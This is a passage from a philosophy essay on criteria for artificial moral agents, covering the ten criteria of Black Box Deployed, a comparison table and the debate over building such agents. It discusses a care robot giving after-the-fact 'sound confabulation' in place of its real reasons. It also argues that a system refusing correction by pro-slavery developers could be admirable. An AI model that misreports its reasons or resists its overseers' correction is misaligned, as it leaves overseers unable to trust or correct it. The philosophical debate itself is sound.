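*Black Box Deployed* proposes ten criteria for systems built on language models, on the grounds that older criteria assumed machines with readable rules. The ten criteria are moral concordance, context sensitivity, normative integrity, metaethical awareness, systemic resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination.

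A system has moral concordance if its behaviour stays within what people could ethically defend. Evaluators might check this by giving it many dilemmas. It has metaethical awareness if it acknowledges reasonable disagreement instead of treating its own moral judgements as final. It is corrigible if people can reliably correct it, and evaluators would measure how quickly and effectively its behaviour changes after feedback or retraining.

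Partial transparency means giving people a useful account of a decision, even if it does not describe what caused the decision. *Black Box Deployed* accepts what it calls "sound confabulation", a well-reasoned justification that the system produces after the fact. By this standard, a care robot could give a good reason for skipping a patient's wash even if that was not its real reason. The paper correctly points out that people often invent their reasons afterwards too, but when we discover that a nurse has done this, we usually trust her explanations less.

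*Black Box Deployed* presents its ten criteria as a test of good conduct, not of agency. It assumes that these systems are not moral agents and says responsibility probably lies with designers, companies or regulators. It accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person without being one, provided the actor always behaves as a virtuous person would.

Corrigibility is desirable in a product, but it shows how far good conduct in a machine can differ from moral agency. A nurse whose employer cannot retrain her overnight is no less a moral agent. Corrigibility may also conflict with moral imagination, which includes the ability to criticise flawed norms. According to *Black Box Deployed*, a system trained on texts from the time of American slavery might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape, though an ideal system would hopefully see past its training. But if developers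 who supported slavery then corrected that system, a perfectly corrigible one would go back to condemning Huck, whereas we would admire a person who refused such correction.

### How the criteria compare

The table applies all these criteria to a robot vacuum, EthEl and a current language-model agent, meaning a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks by itself. Verdicts marked "stated" come from the source, and those marked "inferred" follow from applying its criteria.

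| Criteria | What they require | What would count as evidence | Robot vacuum | Care robot (EthEl) | Current language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullins's three tests | Independence from direct control, apparent intentions to do good or harm, apparent grasp of a responsibility | Behaviour that people can explain only in these terms | Not a full moral agent (inferred) | Not a full moral agent (inferred) | Passes the autonomy test; the rest is doubtful (inferred) |
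| Moral Turing test | Moral conversation or conduct like a person's, or no worse | Judges' guesses or comparisons | Fails (inferred) | Fails in conversation (inferred) | Probably passes the comparative version (inferred) |
| Moor's four kinds | For full agency, ethical judgement plus consciousness, intentionality and free will | Decisions and justifications for competence; no agreed evidence for consciousness | Implicit agent at most (inferred) | Explicit agent in a narrow field (inferred) | Arguably an explicit agent (inferred) |
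| Asaro's continuum | For full agency, possibly consciousness, self-awareness and reflection on its own ethics | The robot's role, design and ability to learn | Amoral (inferred) | Moral intelligence (inferred) | Dynamic moral intelligence at most (inferred) |
| DeBaets's four requirements | Body, learning, empathy, orientation to the good | Actions that respond to others' needs and improve with experience | No (stated of all machines in 2014) | No (stated of all machines in 2014) | No, if it acts only on computers (inferred) |
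| Artificial phronesis | A working equivalent of practical wisdom | Good judgement in new situations | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) |
| Semler's four capacities | Intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, moral understanding | Signs of real mental states, and moral reasoning that carries over to new cases | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (stated of AI systems up to 2025) |
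| *Black Box Deployed* | Ten kinds of good conduct | Dilemmas, attempts to mislead the system, response to correction | Not applicable (inferred) | Not applicable, as it follows explicit rules (inferred) | Not a moral agent (stated); its conduct needs testing |

None of the criteria makes the vacuum a full moral agent, so that case doesn't help us choose among them. Language-model agents are a better test, because they do best on criteria we can check by asking questions. Anyone who concludes from such an agent's good explanations of right and wrong that it understands them should also be willing to predict what it would do when acting on those explanations meant giving something up.

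### Should anyone build an artificial moral agent?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, ask whether we need such machines at all. By an artificial moral agent, they mean a robot that can reason about moral questions without a person's input at the time, going beyond questions of safety. This is a weaker notion than Sullins's, since the robot need not be responsible for anything. They examine the reasons people give for building such robots, among them that their arrival is inevitable, that they would prevent harm, and that the public would trust them. They find every reason inadequate and argue that companies should not go on developing these robots for sale until someone offers better ones.

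Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the claim that robots must reason morally to avoid hurting people, since many dangerous machines are kept safe without moral reasoning. Lawn mowers have blade guards, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Even an unpredictable machine can be harmless in a restricted setting, as AlphaGo is when it makes a surprising move in Go. They also worry that calling a safe robot "moral" encourages people to think it cares about them, which may help to sell it.

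Formosa and Ryan replied that there is a strong case for responsibly developing artificial moral agents and using them in some settings. They agree that machines should be safe, but they defend robots that can adapt explicit ethical principles to new situations. They answer the objection that people will never agree on which ethics to program by arguing that people agree on a good deal, including that it is wrong to kill for fun, and that medicine already has widely accepted principles. They also deny that making some robots into moral agents would oblige us to free all robots, since a robot vacuum, for example, needs no advanced moral capacities.

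Safety features work well when a safe option exists. A blade guard protects a gardener's fingers and barely hinders her work. When Edith refuses her heart tablet, however, leaving her alone may endanger her health, and pressing her to take it overrides her wishes. A robot that has to respond needs some way to weigh her health against her wishes, which a safety feature like a guard cannot provide. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that a nurse should decide instead. That is often better, but it requires the care home to have a nurse awake and on duty.

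Fabio Fossa, a contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, argues that if a task requires some form of moral agency from a person, handing it to an autonomous machine necessarily gives the machine a moral role. The replacement of lift attendants by automatic lifts suggests that this claim is too strong, because designers can sometimes rearrange a job so that the machine has no moral decisions to make.

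The case against building artificial moral agents is strongest for robots that would pass all of Sullins's tests. Such a robot would have rights, so a care home that bought one to bring Edith her tablets could not switch it off or reprogram it without good reason. Formosa and Ryan mostly set aside conscious machines and defend more limited ones, many of which they think we could still use as we liked. Their reply gives a care home good reasons to buy a better EthEl, but much weaker reasons to buy the robot nurse Sullins imagined.
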